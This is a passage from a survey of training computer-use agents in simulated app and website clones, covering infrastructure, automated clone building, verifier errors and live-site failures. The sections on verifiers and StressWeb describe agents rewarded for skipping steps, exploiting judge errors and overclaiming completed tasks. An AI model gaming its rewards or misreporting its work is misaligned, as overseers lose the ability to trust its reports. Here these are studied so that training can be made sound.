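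A slow network response may also change what the agent sees at a given moment. Most clones avoid outside services, and the web clones in *CUA-Gym* also leave out login procedures, rate limits and rare server failures. Garg and colleagues instead let the researcher add delays and faults deliberately. Their ride-hailing clone, for example, can be set to fail in every attempt while it looks for a driver. An agent can then practise recovering from the fault, and its attempts can still be compared fairly.

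Attempts must not affect one another. In *CUA-Gym*, many attempts can share one running application, but each has its own session, and every change, upload and reset applies only to that session. A developer can also load different starting data into the same email clone, such as an empty inbox or a large backlog, without changing its code.

The model's choices remain random, and training depends on this. If the model always took its most likely action in a perfectly deterministic clone, every attempt in a group would be identical, leaving nothing to compare. Pandya and colleagues therefore let the model choose partly at random during training, but have it take its most likely action during testing so that lucky choices don't inflate the score.

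Small variations in timing also remain, and a model can learn to allow for them. During training, the *CUA-Gym* model began to send predictable sequences, such as clicking File, Export and PDF, in a single turn. It didn't do this with actions that depended on a network response or an unpredictable dialogue box.

### Running thousands of copies

Running many copies of real desktop software takes a lot of hardware. Gao and colleagues give each virtual desktop 10 processor cores and 40 GB of memory, and run more than 200 at once. Together these use more than 2,000 cores and 8 TB of memory, not counting the specialised chips that run the model. If the 2,000 virtual machines used for *CUA-Gym* were the same size, they would need 20,000 cores and 80 TB.

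Much of this is duplication, since every copy loads the same programs. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) starts the application once and shares it among many attempts. Each attempt stores only its own changes to the database, files and browser profile, in a "state capsule". When the agent reads something, the system combines the shared original with the changes in that attempt's capsule. Anything the agent writes goes only into that capsule.

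This means a new copy takes very little time and storage. For a shop with a 3.6 GB database, creating a copy took 0.07 seconds and about 0.1 MB of extra storage. Duplicating the data in full took 5.5 seconds and almost 4 GB.

They also compared the whole system with the usual arrangement, in which every attempt gets its own container, a sealed-off package holding the complete application. The benchmarks were WebArena and VisualWebArena, which are sets of cloned websites, and OSWorld, a set of Linux desktop tasks. Memory and storage are in mebibytes (a mebibyte is slightly more than a million bytes).

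| Benchmark | Memory per copy | Extra storage per copy | Increase in attempts per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 2,103 → 464 | 6,757 → 13 | 2.2 times |
| VisualWebArena | 1,745 → 190 | 6,504 → 13 | 6.2 times |
| OSWorld | 2,654 → 837 | 63 → 29 | 3.1 times |

At these rates, 2,000 copies of the WebArena sites would need about 0.9 tebibytes of memory instead of 4, which would fit on the single machine used for the tests. But Yan and colleagues ran only eight copies at a time, so the savings may not hold at that scale. The benefit also depends on the application. Resetting a clone of the programming site GitLab was 5.5 times as fast as before, while resetting one of the shops was only 3% faster.

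When attempts share a system, data from one can leak into another, and an attempt can receive a mixture of data from before and after a reset. To prevent this mixing, the system stops accepting requests, waits for unfinished ones to end, prepares the new state and then switches to it in a single step. In a stress test, old and new data mixed in all 100 trials without these precautions, and in none with them.

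A cheaper simulator is useful only if it still behaves like the original. Models trained on the shared system finished within 0.6 percentage points of models trained in separate containers, which is reassuring. But when the researchers tested four existing models on all three benchmarks, all 12 scores were higher on the shared system, with one rising from 24.4% to 34.4%. If both systems behaved identically, some of the scores should have fallen. The cause is unclear, though faster responses may have prevented timeouts. Either way, how a developer runs a simulator can change how hard its tasks are.

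Gao and colleagues also built imitation phone and desktop interfaces from ordinary web code, which a browser can display without a virtual machine. These interfaces are light enough that thousands of them can run at once on the computers already used for training.

Even with efficient simulators, collecting attempts usually takes longer than learning from them. An interface may need several seconds to respond to an action, and the longest attempts delay the rest. Gao and colleagues therefore used 12 groups of machines to generate attempts while 4 others updated the model. If a simulator crashes, their system excludes that attempt from the calculation, because scoring it zero would penalise the model for the simulator's failure.

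### Building clones with coding agents

Five recent projects show how much the scale and the method of grading can vary.

| Project | Environments | Tasks | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL, by Garg and colleagues | 11 websites | 112 | Code for changes, a model for answers |
| *CUA-Gym* | 94 web clones and 16 desktop programs | 32,112 | Code |
| Echoverse, by Pandya and colleagues | 10 detailed applications and 2 collections of page controls | 353 in the reinforcement learning set | A model comparing database records |
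| VeriEnv, by Chae and colleagues | 149 websites | 7,400 | Code |
| MintAct's lightweight environments, by Gao and colleagues | 3,348 phone and desktop interfaces | About 16,300 | A model |

Garg and colleagues built REAL, a small set of polished sites that imitate services such as Airbnb, Gmail and Uber. People with no prior information about the sites completed 96% of the tasks within three minutes each, which is good evidence that both the sites and the tasks work. But REAL has too few tasks for large-scale training. A single training step in *CUA-Gym* uses 128 tasks, more than REAL contains.

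Expanding such a collection by hand would take hours of expert effort per task, according to *CUA-Gym*, because the instruction, the starting state and the verifier all have to fit together. At three hours each, the paper's 32,112 tasks would take one person almost 50 years of full-time work.

Its developers used coding agents to build the web clones. For each clone, one agent studies the real application and writes a specification, and a second writes the code. A third tries every button and form and reports any differences from the specification. The second and third agents repeat their steps until the clone matches the specification.

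Other agents then create the tasks. The Generator writes one script that sets up the starting state and another that produces the finished state, and runs them on two virtual machines. The Discriminator writes the verifier. It can read the instruction and inspect both machines, but it can't see the Generator's scripts. An agent that did both jobs would tend to write a verifier that checks whether the agent's own procedure had run, which might reject someone who completed the task another way.

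The system accepts a task only if both scripts run without errors, the verifier gives 0 to the starting state and 1 to the finished state, and the verifier's code contains no banned shortcuts. These shortcuts include awarding points just because a file exists, and writing a comment such as "assume X is correct" and then adding points without checking. The agents get five rounds to meet these conditions. Most of the failures that remain after that come from ambiguous or impossible instructions, which more attempts at the scripts wouldn't fix.

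Next, several language models vote on the quality of each task, and a strong model tries to complete it. The voting removed about 3,100 tasks and the trial runs removed another 1,278, together roughly 12% of the total. During the trial runs, a second judge looks at a screenshot of the result, and the task goes back for revision if this judge disagrees with the verifier. This can catch a chart that has the right numbers but no axis labels.

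Pandya and colleagues put more work into fewer applications. Their agents turn a set of example tasks into a list of specific claims about what the application must do, then generate the application and test it. Other agents group the failures by cause and fix them. An application moves on only when at least 95% of its claims hold and no serious fault remains.

Repairs continue after training begins, because a failed attempt may reveal a fault in the clone. In EchoStay, many bookings failed because a control for setting the number of guests didn't work properly for agents. Fixing it raised the share of those bookings that could be completed from 48% to 78%. In a messaging clone, the verifier no longer matched the data, and correcting it raised the share of tasks that could be graded from 34% to 99%. The repair agents are not allowed to make a task easier just to improve the success rate.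 All this takes much more effort per application, and people still supervise the process.

VeriEnv is among the cheaper ways to build a simulator. Its coding agent works mainly from screenshots of a real site and produces a working imitation, a database and a set of commands for inspecting it. In early 2026, each site took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, including debugging and writing the tasks, so all 149 sites would have cost about $540.

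The low price reduces the quality of the clones, which can look much better than they work. Four graduate students rated the appearance of a sample of the sites at 4.7 out of 5, but search worked only 81% of the time. They judged 90% of the tasks possible and 76% of the verifiers correct. The sample contained only about 30 examples, so the true figure for the verifiers could plausibly be between 60% and 90%.

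For MintAct's lightweight environments, Gao and colleagues began with skills instead of applications. A model went through recordings of people and agents using phones and computers, and listed the skills involved, such as filling in a form or setting a reminder. Coding agents then adapted one of four basic operating-system interfaces to exercise each group of skills. This produced very varied environments with few resources, but a language model judges whether the agent has succeeded. The same judge scores the project's own synthetic tests, so a model that learned to exploit the judge's errors in training would also score well on those tests. This is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because scores also rose on outside benchmarks that have their own checks.

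### When the verifier is wrong

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, whether or not the reward was deserved. Suppose the verifier for the London booking checks the listing but not the dates. An agent that never sets the dates still gets the full reward, and it has fewer chances to make a mistake than one that sets them correctly. Its attempts will therefore be rewarded more often, and training will favour skipping the dates even if the model has no intention to cheat.

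Even a small error rate can do great damage on hard tasks. If a fraction *p* of attempts truly succeed and the verifier wrongly passes a fraction *f* of the failures, the share of rewarded attempts that deserve their reward is

*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If *f* is 5% and half of attempts truly succeed, this share is 95%. If only 1% truly succeed, it falls to 17%, so about five out of six rewards go to failures. Skills at which the agent rarely succeeds therefore need especially accurate verifiers.

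A fault in the clone or verifier can also cause a good attempt to be marked as a failure, and the model may then learn to avoid a feature that works. *CUA-Gym* warns its agents about one mundane error of this kind. A common tool for reading spreadsheets returns the text of a formula by default, such as "=SUM(A1:A10)", instead of its result, so a verifier that expects a number would reject a correct spreadsheet.

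Vague instructions make errors more likely, because many results could count as correct. Amazon AGI Lab contrasts "Buy a shirt" with "Buy the cheapest blue cotton shirt available in size M". The second is harder for the agent but easier to verify.

Developers sometimes accept a less reliable signal because it gives the model more guidance. A database can show whether a booking succeeded, but it reveals little about most of the steps along the way. Pandya and colleagues therefore give each step the reward

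*R* = *R*_outcome + *R*_step

*R*_outcome comes from the database check and is the same for every step in the attempt. *R*_step is 1 if a model classifies the action as useful based on the screenshots, and 0 otherwise. A useful step can therefore earn some credit even if the attempt fails.

This again risks teaching the agent to please the judge. To limit that risk, the researchers tell the judge to ignore the agent's own explanations, remove the credit for the last step if the outcome is wrong, and subtract a penalty for stopping with the task done incorrectly. They also leave step rewards out of their tests. If the model had only learned to collect step credit, its training reward would have risen while its test score stayed flat. In their run, the training reward and the test score both rose.

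The evidence for *CUA-Gym* is similar but less direct. Scores on an outside benchmark rose along with the training reward, which would be unlikely if the model were mainly exploiting bad verifiers. But CUA-Gym's developers acknowledge that separating the agents and banning certain shortcuts can't rule out subtler faults, such as a check that is too loose.

### Choosing tasks at the right difficulty

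Developers also test how hard each task is before training on it, so that fewer groups of attempts end with identical scores. Echoverse keeps tasks that the agent solves in one to three of four attempts, a rule that requires few attempts but is imprecise. A task with a 50% success rate passes this test 87.5% of the time. One with a 5% success rate passes only 18.5% of the time, although it could still be useful in a large group of attempts.

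Gao and colleagues measure each task's success rate over eight attempts and favour tasks near 50%. These measurements go out of date as the model improves, so they also discard groups of attempts that all have the same result during training. Amazon AGI Lab keeps a running record of recent results and concentrates on tasks that the model currently solves about 30% to 70% of the time.

Developers also need to know whether a task that nobody has solved is difficult or impossible. *CUA-Gym* removes tasks that its strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fails in every trial. This removes many broken tasks, but also valid ones that are too hard for that model, which may be the ones a better agent most needs to practise. Pandya and colleagues instead use an agent that can read the application's code and database as well as operate its interface. This agent checks whether the application allows the task,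 so a task can stay in the collection even if no current model can complete it.

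## What training in simulators has achieved for computer use

The clearest evidence that practice in clones improves agents comes from three open projects that published scores for the same model before and after training: *CUA-Gym*, Echoverse and WildAWM. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced WildAWM in October. Its simulators imitate a whole personal computer, so an agent can click through websites, type commands, or directly call services such as email.

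All the trained models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. In a name such as 35B-A3B, the first number is the model's size in billions of parameters, and the second is how many billions it uses for each token.

| Project | Model | Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CUA-Gym* | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| | | | WebArena | 40.8% | 44.5% |
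| *CUA-Gym* | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% | 72.6% |
| | | | WebArena | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Echoverse | Qwen3.5-9B | Imitation | 14 tests in its own clones | 36.5% | 67.1% |
| Echoverse | The same model after imitation | Reinforcement learning | 125 held-out tasks in five clones | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| WildAWM | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Average of eight outside benchmarks | 42.8% | 53.4% |
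| WildAWM | Qwen3.5-4B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Average of eight outside benchmarks | 21.8% | 30.0% |

On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld desktop tasks, training raised the smaller *CUA-Gym* model's score to match that of the untrained larger one, which has 11 times as many parameters. After training, the larger model scored almost as high as its teacher, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (72.9%).

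Some of the desktop programs in this test also appeared in training, and two, a spreadsheet and a code editor, were among the areas that improved most. WebArena is a stricter test of transfer because its cloned sites were not among the 94 used in training. The gains there were only 3.7 and 2.0 points. If the researchers used all 812 WebArena tasks, a gain of 2.0 points is about 16 more tasks completed, which could easily be chance. They ran each of their largest experiments only once.

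### Separating imitation from practice

Reinforcement learning is the better test of Patel's claim that repetition can make up for inefficient learning, because the student model improves through its own attempts. Imitating a stronger model's successful attempts passes on a skill that the stronger model already has.

Reinforcement learning produced the whole gain for the smaller *CUA-Gym* model. After imitating successful attempts by Claude, the model scored about 53% on OSWorld-Verified, slightly below its original score. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 62.1%.

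Most of the Echoverse improvement came from imitation. Pandya and colleagues had GPT-5.4 attempt tasks in 12 environments and kept 21,009 successful attempts. The model trained on these attempts averaged within 14 points of GPT-5.4's 80.7%. Its score rose from 6.5% to 56.0% in a clone of a machine-learning platform, and it scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 in the banking and email clones. But 12 of the 14 tests used environments it had trained in, so they mainly measure how well it learned those applications.

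The gains were much smaller on public websites, which were not part of the agent's training. Its score rose from 66.5% to 71.5% on WebVoyager and from 40.5% to 43.4% on Online-Mind2Web, a similar set of tasks.

Pandya and colleagues then continued with reinforcement learning in five of the clones, and the model's score rose from 58.8% to 68.0%. This gain can't be added to the earlier one because it comes from a different set of tasks. Before this training, the same model had averaged 67.1% on the 14 tests. The gain was about 12 of 125 tasks in a single run. A score based on so few tasks has a standard error of about 4 points, so the true gain could be considerably smaller or larger.

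Wang and colleagues separated the two stages more fully. On a common set of tasks, their larger model passed 38.7% before training, 46.2% after imitating the open model GLM-5.2, and 48.4% after reinforcement learning as well. Reinforcement learning without any demonstrations raised the eight-benchmark average from 42.8% to 48.1%, half the gain from the full method, so the model could learn from its own attempts but learned more when it first saw a stronger model succeed.

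Reinforcement learning helped most with long tasks. On three of the benchmarks, the imitation-only model solved 34.9% of the tasks within 40 steps, and the fully trained model solved 36.8%. Given up to 120 steps, the imitation-only model solved another 9.7% of the tasks, and the fully trained model another 17.0%. Neither kind of training clearly helped with the hardest quarter of the tasks, most of which GLM-5.2 also failed.

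Echoverse and WildAWM made far fewer attempts per task than a full *CUA-Gym* run did or than Patel estimated. The Echoverse run made 6,400 attempts at 353 tasks, or about 18 each, and WildAWM made at most about 30 per task. But both models had already learned from demonstrations, and these counts exclude any practice their teachers needed.

The WildAWM model learned to use the graphical interface less and to rely more on commands and other tools. The graphical interface accounted for 16.3% of its tool calls before training, 4.3% after imitation and 1.6% after reinforcement learning. This is often a sensible way to get work done, but it makes WildAWM weak evidence that practice improves clicking and reading screens. *CUA-Gym* is better evidence because its agent worked from screenshots.

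### More tasks, more applications or more demonstrations

*CUA-Gym* first varied the number of training tasks, running the same reinforcement learning on sets of about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000. The largest set gave the best results throughout training. Scores with the two smaller sets levelled off closer to the starting score of 53%, while scores with the largest showed no sign of levelling off.

At any given step, all three runs had made the same number of attempts. The run with 1,400 tasks repeated each task about every 11 steps, compared with every 94 steps for the run with the largest set. The advantage therefore came from the greater variety of tasks rather than the amount of practice.

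A second experiment varied the number of applications. It used imitation only, because reinforcement learning would have cost too much.

| Applications | Demonstrations | Demonstrations per application |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 80 | 3,000 | 38 |
| 80 | 6,000 | 75 |

Increasing the number of training applications from 10 to 80, with the total number of demonstrations fixed, improved the OSWorld-Verified score modestly. Doubling the demonstrations to 6,000 then improved it substantially more. The researchers nevertheless write that more environments bring gains that "trajectory volume alone cannot recover". Their experiments can't show this, because they never trained a model on 6,000 demonstrations from only 10 applications. Such a model might have done just as well as the one trained on 80 applications.

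Pandya and colleagues have better evidence that varied environments help. They increased the number of demonstrations from 6,400 to about 20,000 while keeping the same environments in the same proportions. Scores in the clones kept rising, but on live sites the WebVoyager score only went from 54.8% to 55.6%, and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. (These scores are lower than the earlier ones partly because the agent connected without the service that gets past blocks on automated visitors.) In contrast, adding environments raised both the average score in the clones and the WebVoyager score.

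The Echoverse paper doesn't report holding the number of demonstrations constant as environments were added. But extra demonstrations alone had stopped helping on live sites, so the variety of environments is the likelier cause of the improvement. This is compatible with the *CUA-Gym* result, since that experiment stopped at 6,000 demonstrations, before the point where more stopped helping the Echoverse model. More clones are useful only if they are good enough, because practice in shallow ones can make an agent worse on the real site.

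When Pandya and colleagues added their clone of a code-hosting site to an earlier, smaller training mix, the agent's success rate on the real GitHub rose from 58.5% to 63.4%.

### Drilling a single control

An agent that can search a booking site may still fail to select "the second week of March" on its calendar. Another cloned booking site would give it only one more calendar to practise on. Pandya and colleagues instead built 100 pages for choosing dates, using six kinds of control in ten settings, such as different industries. Some tasks also required reasoning, such as finding the date "10 business days after a start date".

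They then tested the agent on 80 pages with ten other kinds of date control, including scroll wheels and pickers for financial quarters. For search filters, they used 200 pages for training and 100 pages with unfamiliar, more complex panels for testing. All the training was by imitation.

| Practised on | Unseen date controls | Unseen filter panels |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 34.0% | 62.8% |
| Date controls | 54.0% | 82.1% |
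| Filters | 50.7% | 84.1% |
| Both | 57.3% | 84.8% |

The agents learned more than the layouts they had practised on. But practice with filters improved date selection by 16.7 points, almost as much as the 20 points from practice with dates. Much of the benefit must therefore come from something both kinds of practice teach, perhaps checking that a click has worked or knowing when to stop. The starting model had received only enough training to use the browser's actions, so it still had many general habits to learn.

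The drills also raised the score on Online-Mind2Web from 29.5% to 34.3%, so some of the improvement carried over to live sites. But unfamiliar date controls remained difficult. The model trained on all 12 environments completed 52.0% of those tasks, fewer than the model that had practised just the two controls, while GPT-5.4 completed 94.7%.

### Was progress on computer use slow?

Benchmark scores for computer use don't appear to have risen slowly, although Patel's argument relies partly on slow progress. According to a timeline by the news site gentic.news, the OSWorld benchmark appeared in April 2024 with 369 tasks, and its makers released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025 after fixing more than 300 faults.

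Anthropic's Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld in 2024 and 72.5% in early 2026, according to GReverse's *How Claude's Computer Use Accuracy Soared from 15% to 72.5%* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% in the comparison published with *CUA-Gym* in May 2026. By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the best system of any kind 90.2% on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the officially verified results. Fable 5 used only the graphical interface, without writing code or reading a text description of the screen. Claude's failure rate fell from 85% to 14% in under two years, although some of the improvement may come from the corrections to the tasks.

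Computer use was slow only in comparison with coding and mathematics. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, compared them in July 2025 in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* A model's "time horizon" is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon for computer use was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks, but it was growing at a similar rate. If time horizons double every four months, a gap that size is about two years of progress.

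OSWorld's tasks are short, so high scores on it can hide this gap. On the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5's full-completion rate was 13.0%. Length alone could produce such a drop, because an agent that succeeds at 78.7% of short tasks would complete a chain of eight or nine of them about 13% of the time if its failures were independent. By late November 2026, the best rate on OSWorld 2.0's standard tasks had risen to 32.0%, so performance on long tasks was improving quickly too.

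These scores also depend on the software that connects a model to the computer. In the general-purpose setup that Wang and colleagues used, GPT-5.5 scored 61.5% on a sample of 99 OSWorld-Verified tasks, 17 points below its score in the *CUA-Gym* comparison. Their Qwen3.6 model scored 33.2% before training, while the older Qwen3.5 model of the same size scored 54.5% before training in *CUA-Gym*. This 21-point gap is larger than the gain from training in either project, so comparing scores from different setups is a poor way to measure progress.

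### Explanations for the lag

A lack of replayable practice is one possible reason computer use was behind. Patel mentions two others, poor visual training and limited context. The slow speed of early agents may also have contributed.

The smaller *CUA-Gym* model gained about 9 points through reinforcement learning on screenshots, with no new pre-training, which suggests that poor visual training wasn't the whole problem. Vision may still have been part of it. The WildAWM agent moved away from the graphical interface, perhaps because it worked better with text, although its teacher's habits and the design of its tasks could also explain the change.

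Differences between models also suggest that training specifically for computer use mattered. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a collection of published scores, lists February 2026 results of 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 63.3% for the open model Kimi K2.5, but 20.7% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. A limit that affected all models equally wouldn't produce such a spread, so the most natural explanation is that some developers had trained their models much more for computer use, though not necessarily in simulators. But the scores come from different evaluators, and a capable model can do very badly in a setup that doesn't suit it.

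A 100-turn attempt in *CUA-Gym* could grow to about 200,000 tokens, but the training system could handle only 144,000. *CUA-Gym* therefore replaced older screenshots with short text placeholders. This made training possible, but the agent may lose information it needs later, which is more likely to matter in a task lasting hours.

Slow agents are unpleasant to use and take longer to train, because training has to wait for their attempts to finish. Through practice, the *CUA-Gym* agent learned to send predictable actions together, which shortened its attempts by 33% to 45% with no loss of performance.

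Commercial models have also become faster. In simulations of response times on OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75 minutes and scored about 7 points lower. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, as saying the company had moved on from "aspirationally training for computer use" to providing something of daily value. People had little reason to use an accurate agent that took longer than they did, so greater speed could make computer use seem to arrive suddenly.

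Outsiders can't tell how much of the rise from 15% to 86% came from practice in simulators, because the companies behind the leading models don't publish this. The open projects show what further practice added to a Qwen model that could already complete more than half of the OSWorld-Verified tasks, but not how the model had learned to do that.

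## Where simulated practice fails on live software

Training in a clone can work as well as training on the real application. *GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of a model on live mini-apps inside the Chinese messaging service WeChat and another on synthetic imitations of such apps, then tested both on 149 new tasks in the live apps. The copy trained on imitations completed 42.3% of the tasks and the copy trained on live apps 40.9%, a difference of two tasks. The model had completed 36.9% before this training.

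Unreliable rewards may have made live practice less effective. A second model had to judge success from the screen, and such judges can pass failed attempts. When the agent trained in the imitation apps attempted 149 further tasks in such apps, a judge of this kind passed 71.8% of its attempts, while the apps' own code passed 49.0%.

Both copies of the agent still failed more than half of the live tasks, so matching the results of live practice is a modest standard. Other researchers have looked for specific ways that training on clones leaves an agent unprepared.

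### Shallow clones

A clone can look right but leave out what makes the work difficult. Pandya and colleagues call a clone deep if an agent can complete every workflow in its tasks and each workflow leaves a change in the database that a verifier can check. In a deep email clone, a sent message arrives in the recipient's inbox, and in a deep calendar clone, cancelling a meeting removes it for everyone invited. A banking clone can still be deep without mortgages if no task involves one. A booking site with many pages is still shallow if the agent can't set the number of guests.

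One study tested how the depth of training clones affected an agent's performance on two live sites, Allrecipes (a recipe collection) and Hugging Face (where developers share AI models). One copy of the agent learned from short, self-contained tasks in shallow clones, and another from tasks in deep clones, where early choices affected later steps. Both learned by imitation from similar amounts of data.

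| Training | Live Allrecipes | Live Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Browser actions only | 80% | 48% |
| Shallow clones | 75% | 48% |
| Deep clones | 85% | 65% |

According to the researchers, the agent keeps bad habits, such as repeating a click that does nothing, because they do little harm in a shallow clone. With training in the deep clones, the agent ran out of steps on 9 Hugging Face tasks instead of 15.

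These tests were very small. Hugging Face had 37 tasks, so the rise from 48% to 65% is about six tasks. Allrecipes had a few dozen, so the fall from 80% to 75% is probably one or two tasks and could easily be chance. Pandya and colleagues say the result doesn't measure the value of depth, but they do treat it as evidence that shallow practice can be worse than none, a claim that depends on those one or two recipe tasks. The experiment also changed both the clones and the tasks, so the longer tasks may have helped as much as the deeper software.

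A related Microsoft project, *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence that deep clones are useful. Training on its clones of Allrecipes, Hugging Face, GitHub and Apple's website raised an agent's success on the four live sites from 73.4% to 83.4%, despite the live sites' advertisements, delays and different layouts. The comparison agent had learned from a small amount of data from unrelated sites and received no extra data to match the clone training, so some of the ten-point gain could have come from extra practice of any kind.

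Clones can also contain faults, and removing those faults seems to help. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compared agents trained on synthetic websites with and without automated checks. The agent trained on checked sites scored 6.2 points higher on a set of WebArena tasks and 14.2 points higher on WebShop. But its training also used a fuller set of rewards, and both tests are simulated.

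### Memorising the clone

Exact resets allow fair comparisons between attempts, but they also let an agent succeed from memory. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) built an extreme example in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They ran a leading model on a benchmark, recorded one successful attempt at each task, and turned the recordings into a script of about one megabyte that repeats the clicks and keystrokes without looking at the screen.

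| Benchmark | Leading model | Blind script |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 of its 201 tasks) | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% |

On OSWorld's desktop tasks and MobileWorld's phone tasks, the script did at least as well as the model it had copied. Suppose that the model solves task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and the researchers record *k* independent attempts. The chance that they get at least one successful recording is

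1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*

If a benchmark is deterministic and always starts a task in the same state, a script that replays a recording of a successful attempt will succeed every time. If the script draws on recordings of *k* attempts at each task, its expected score is the probability that at least one of them succeeds, averaged over all the tasks. This average is the common measure pass@*k*.

A model that solves a task 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. A script made from recordings of those attempts has the same 89% chance, even though it only replays recorded actions. With enough recordings, the script's success rate approaches 100% on every task the model can sometimes solve.

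A high score on a fixed benchmark can't rule out memorisation, although that doesn't show that leading models have memorised OSWorld. Pass@*k* is also a poor measure of an agent's usefulness. Somebody who asks an agent to transfer money needs the first attempt to work, because a failed attempt may already have changed the account.

Training in a fixed clone carries a similar risk. In a full *CUA-Gym* run, the model attempts each task about 190 times from the same starting state, so it could memorize where to click for some steps instead of learning to read the page. Those steps would then fail if a live site moved a button.

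DigiWorld, which D'Oro's team built at Meta, is designed to make memorised routes useless. It has 15 Android apps and 387 scenarios, such as sending money to someone. Each scenario can vary in four ways:

- its details, such as the amount and the recipient
- the data already in the app
- the visual theme
- the screen on which the agent starts

Each of the last three has about ten options, which brings the total to more than 3.2 million valid combinations. The blind script still succeeded only on simple tasks such as logging out, where the button stays in the same place.

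Many random combinations would be impossible, such as a payment larger than the account balance. Before any agent sees a combination, programs check that its details match the data, that the task is possible and that it isn't already complete. AI Engineer's *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), an account of a talk by D'Oro, compares this to a compiler, which turns source code into working software and rejects code with certain errors. The programs likewise check the instruction, the verifier and the data together, and accept only consistent combinations.

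The DigiWorld results also show that developers learn little by repeating a single version of a task. Models tended to solve a given combination either every time or never, with no successes on about 68% of combinations and no failures on about 32%. An agent could therefore pass all ten tests on one version of a task and fail every test on the next.

### What tidy clones leave out

Superficial changes to an app can stop an agent from completing an easy task. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop. They gave seven agents 15 short tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, and varied the apps' colours, fonts, language and text.

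The average success rate of Kimi-VL, a small model, ranged from 63% to 4% depending on the version of the software. On the task of sending a message, Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate ranged from 75% to 20%, and GPT-4o's from 42% to 0%. Some versions contained text written to mislead the agent, so ordinary redesigns would probably cause smaller swings. The models are also much weaker than today's. But the changes that caused problems varied by model. UI-TARS struggled with a dark theme, while Kimi-VL did worst with German or misleading text, so a developer can't solve the problem by avoiding one bad design.

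Live software can also misbehave while the agent is using it. In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites with 149 tasks, then disturbed them in one way at a time. The table shows the average share of checkpoints, or intermediate goals, that eight models passed.

| Condition | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|
| No disturbance | 54% |
| Hidden or redundant elements in the page's code | 50% |
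| Actions fail at random 35% of the time | 46% |
| Rotated, resized or moved elements | 46% |
| Unexpected pop-ups | 43% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31% |
| Some buttons need a double click, with no explanation | 26% |

People passed every checkpoint under every condition. When actions failed at random, they took about ten steps instead of seven. The agents coped fairly well with odd-looking pages, but many couldn't adjust when a familiar action stopped having its usual effect. The agents also became worse at noticing failure. In the worst case, they claimed to have completed 5.3 times as many tasks as they actually had.

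Few real websites require a double click, so the last two rows are a better test of how well agents adapt than of how they would perform on live sites. Random failures and pop-ups are much closer to ordinary use.

Many training clones leave out the disruptions that occur on live sites. The web clones in *CUA-Gym*, for example, have no server failures, slow responses or connections to outside services. An agent that has practised only on fast, reliable pages has no reason to learn to wait, or to check whether a payment went through before paying again. Developers can add some of these disruptions back. *WebForge* (2026) generates websites using real product information and images, then adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays.

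Some live websites block automated visitors, and more practice won't help an agent use them. These blocks lowered the Echoverse agent's WebVoyager score by about 16 points, roughly three times its gain from training.

### Varying a simulator that still resets exactly

A developer can build clones that are both deterministic, which makes learning efficient, and varied, which makes the agent robust. Determinism doesn't require every task to start in the same state or every clone to look the same.

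The solution is to include everything that varies in the starting state:

*s*₀ = (data, appearance, starting screen, faults)

The training program fixes settings such as the app's colours and language within a group of attempts, as it does with random seeds, and picks new values for the next group. OpenApps already allows this because every run begins from a saved copy of the app's complete state, including those settings. A calendar in German with a dark theme resets as exactly as one in English with a light theme.

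Faults can be set in advance, like the lists of random numbers in PEGASUS. Before a group of attempts begins, the program might schedule the fourth request to time out and the ninth to take eight seconds. Every attempt gets the same schedule, but the agent can't see it. An agent that checks whether its booking went through will tend to score higher than one that assumes it did.

Over many groups, the agent learns to maximise

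*J*(π) = E_*c*[E_τ[*r*(τ, *c*)]]

where *c* is a version of the clone. The inner average is the policy's reward over its attempts in that version, and the outer one is taken over all the versions. A memorised route may earn a perfect reward in one version, but it adds almost nothing to the average over thousands.

In domain randomization, robotics researchers vary the textures, lighting and colours in a simulation so that a robot learns to ignore them. The evidence that similar variation helps computer-use agents is mixed. Practice with many kinds of date control helped the Echoverse agent use unfamiliar ones, but a more direct test of the approach went badly.

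*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could find the right element on a web page. Shrinking the page to 70% of its normal size lowered their accuracy by 3 to 8 points. Training one of the models, UI-TARS-1.5, on pages with altered styles, sizes and text made it worse, and training on 25,000 altered examples did more damage than training on 6,500.

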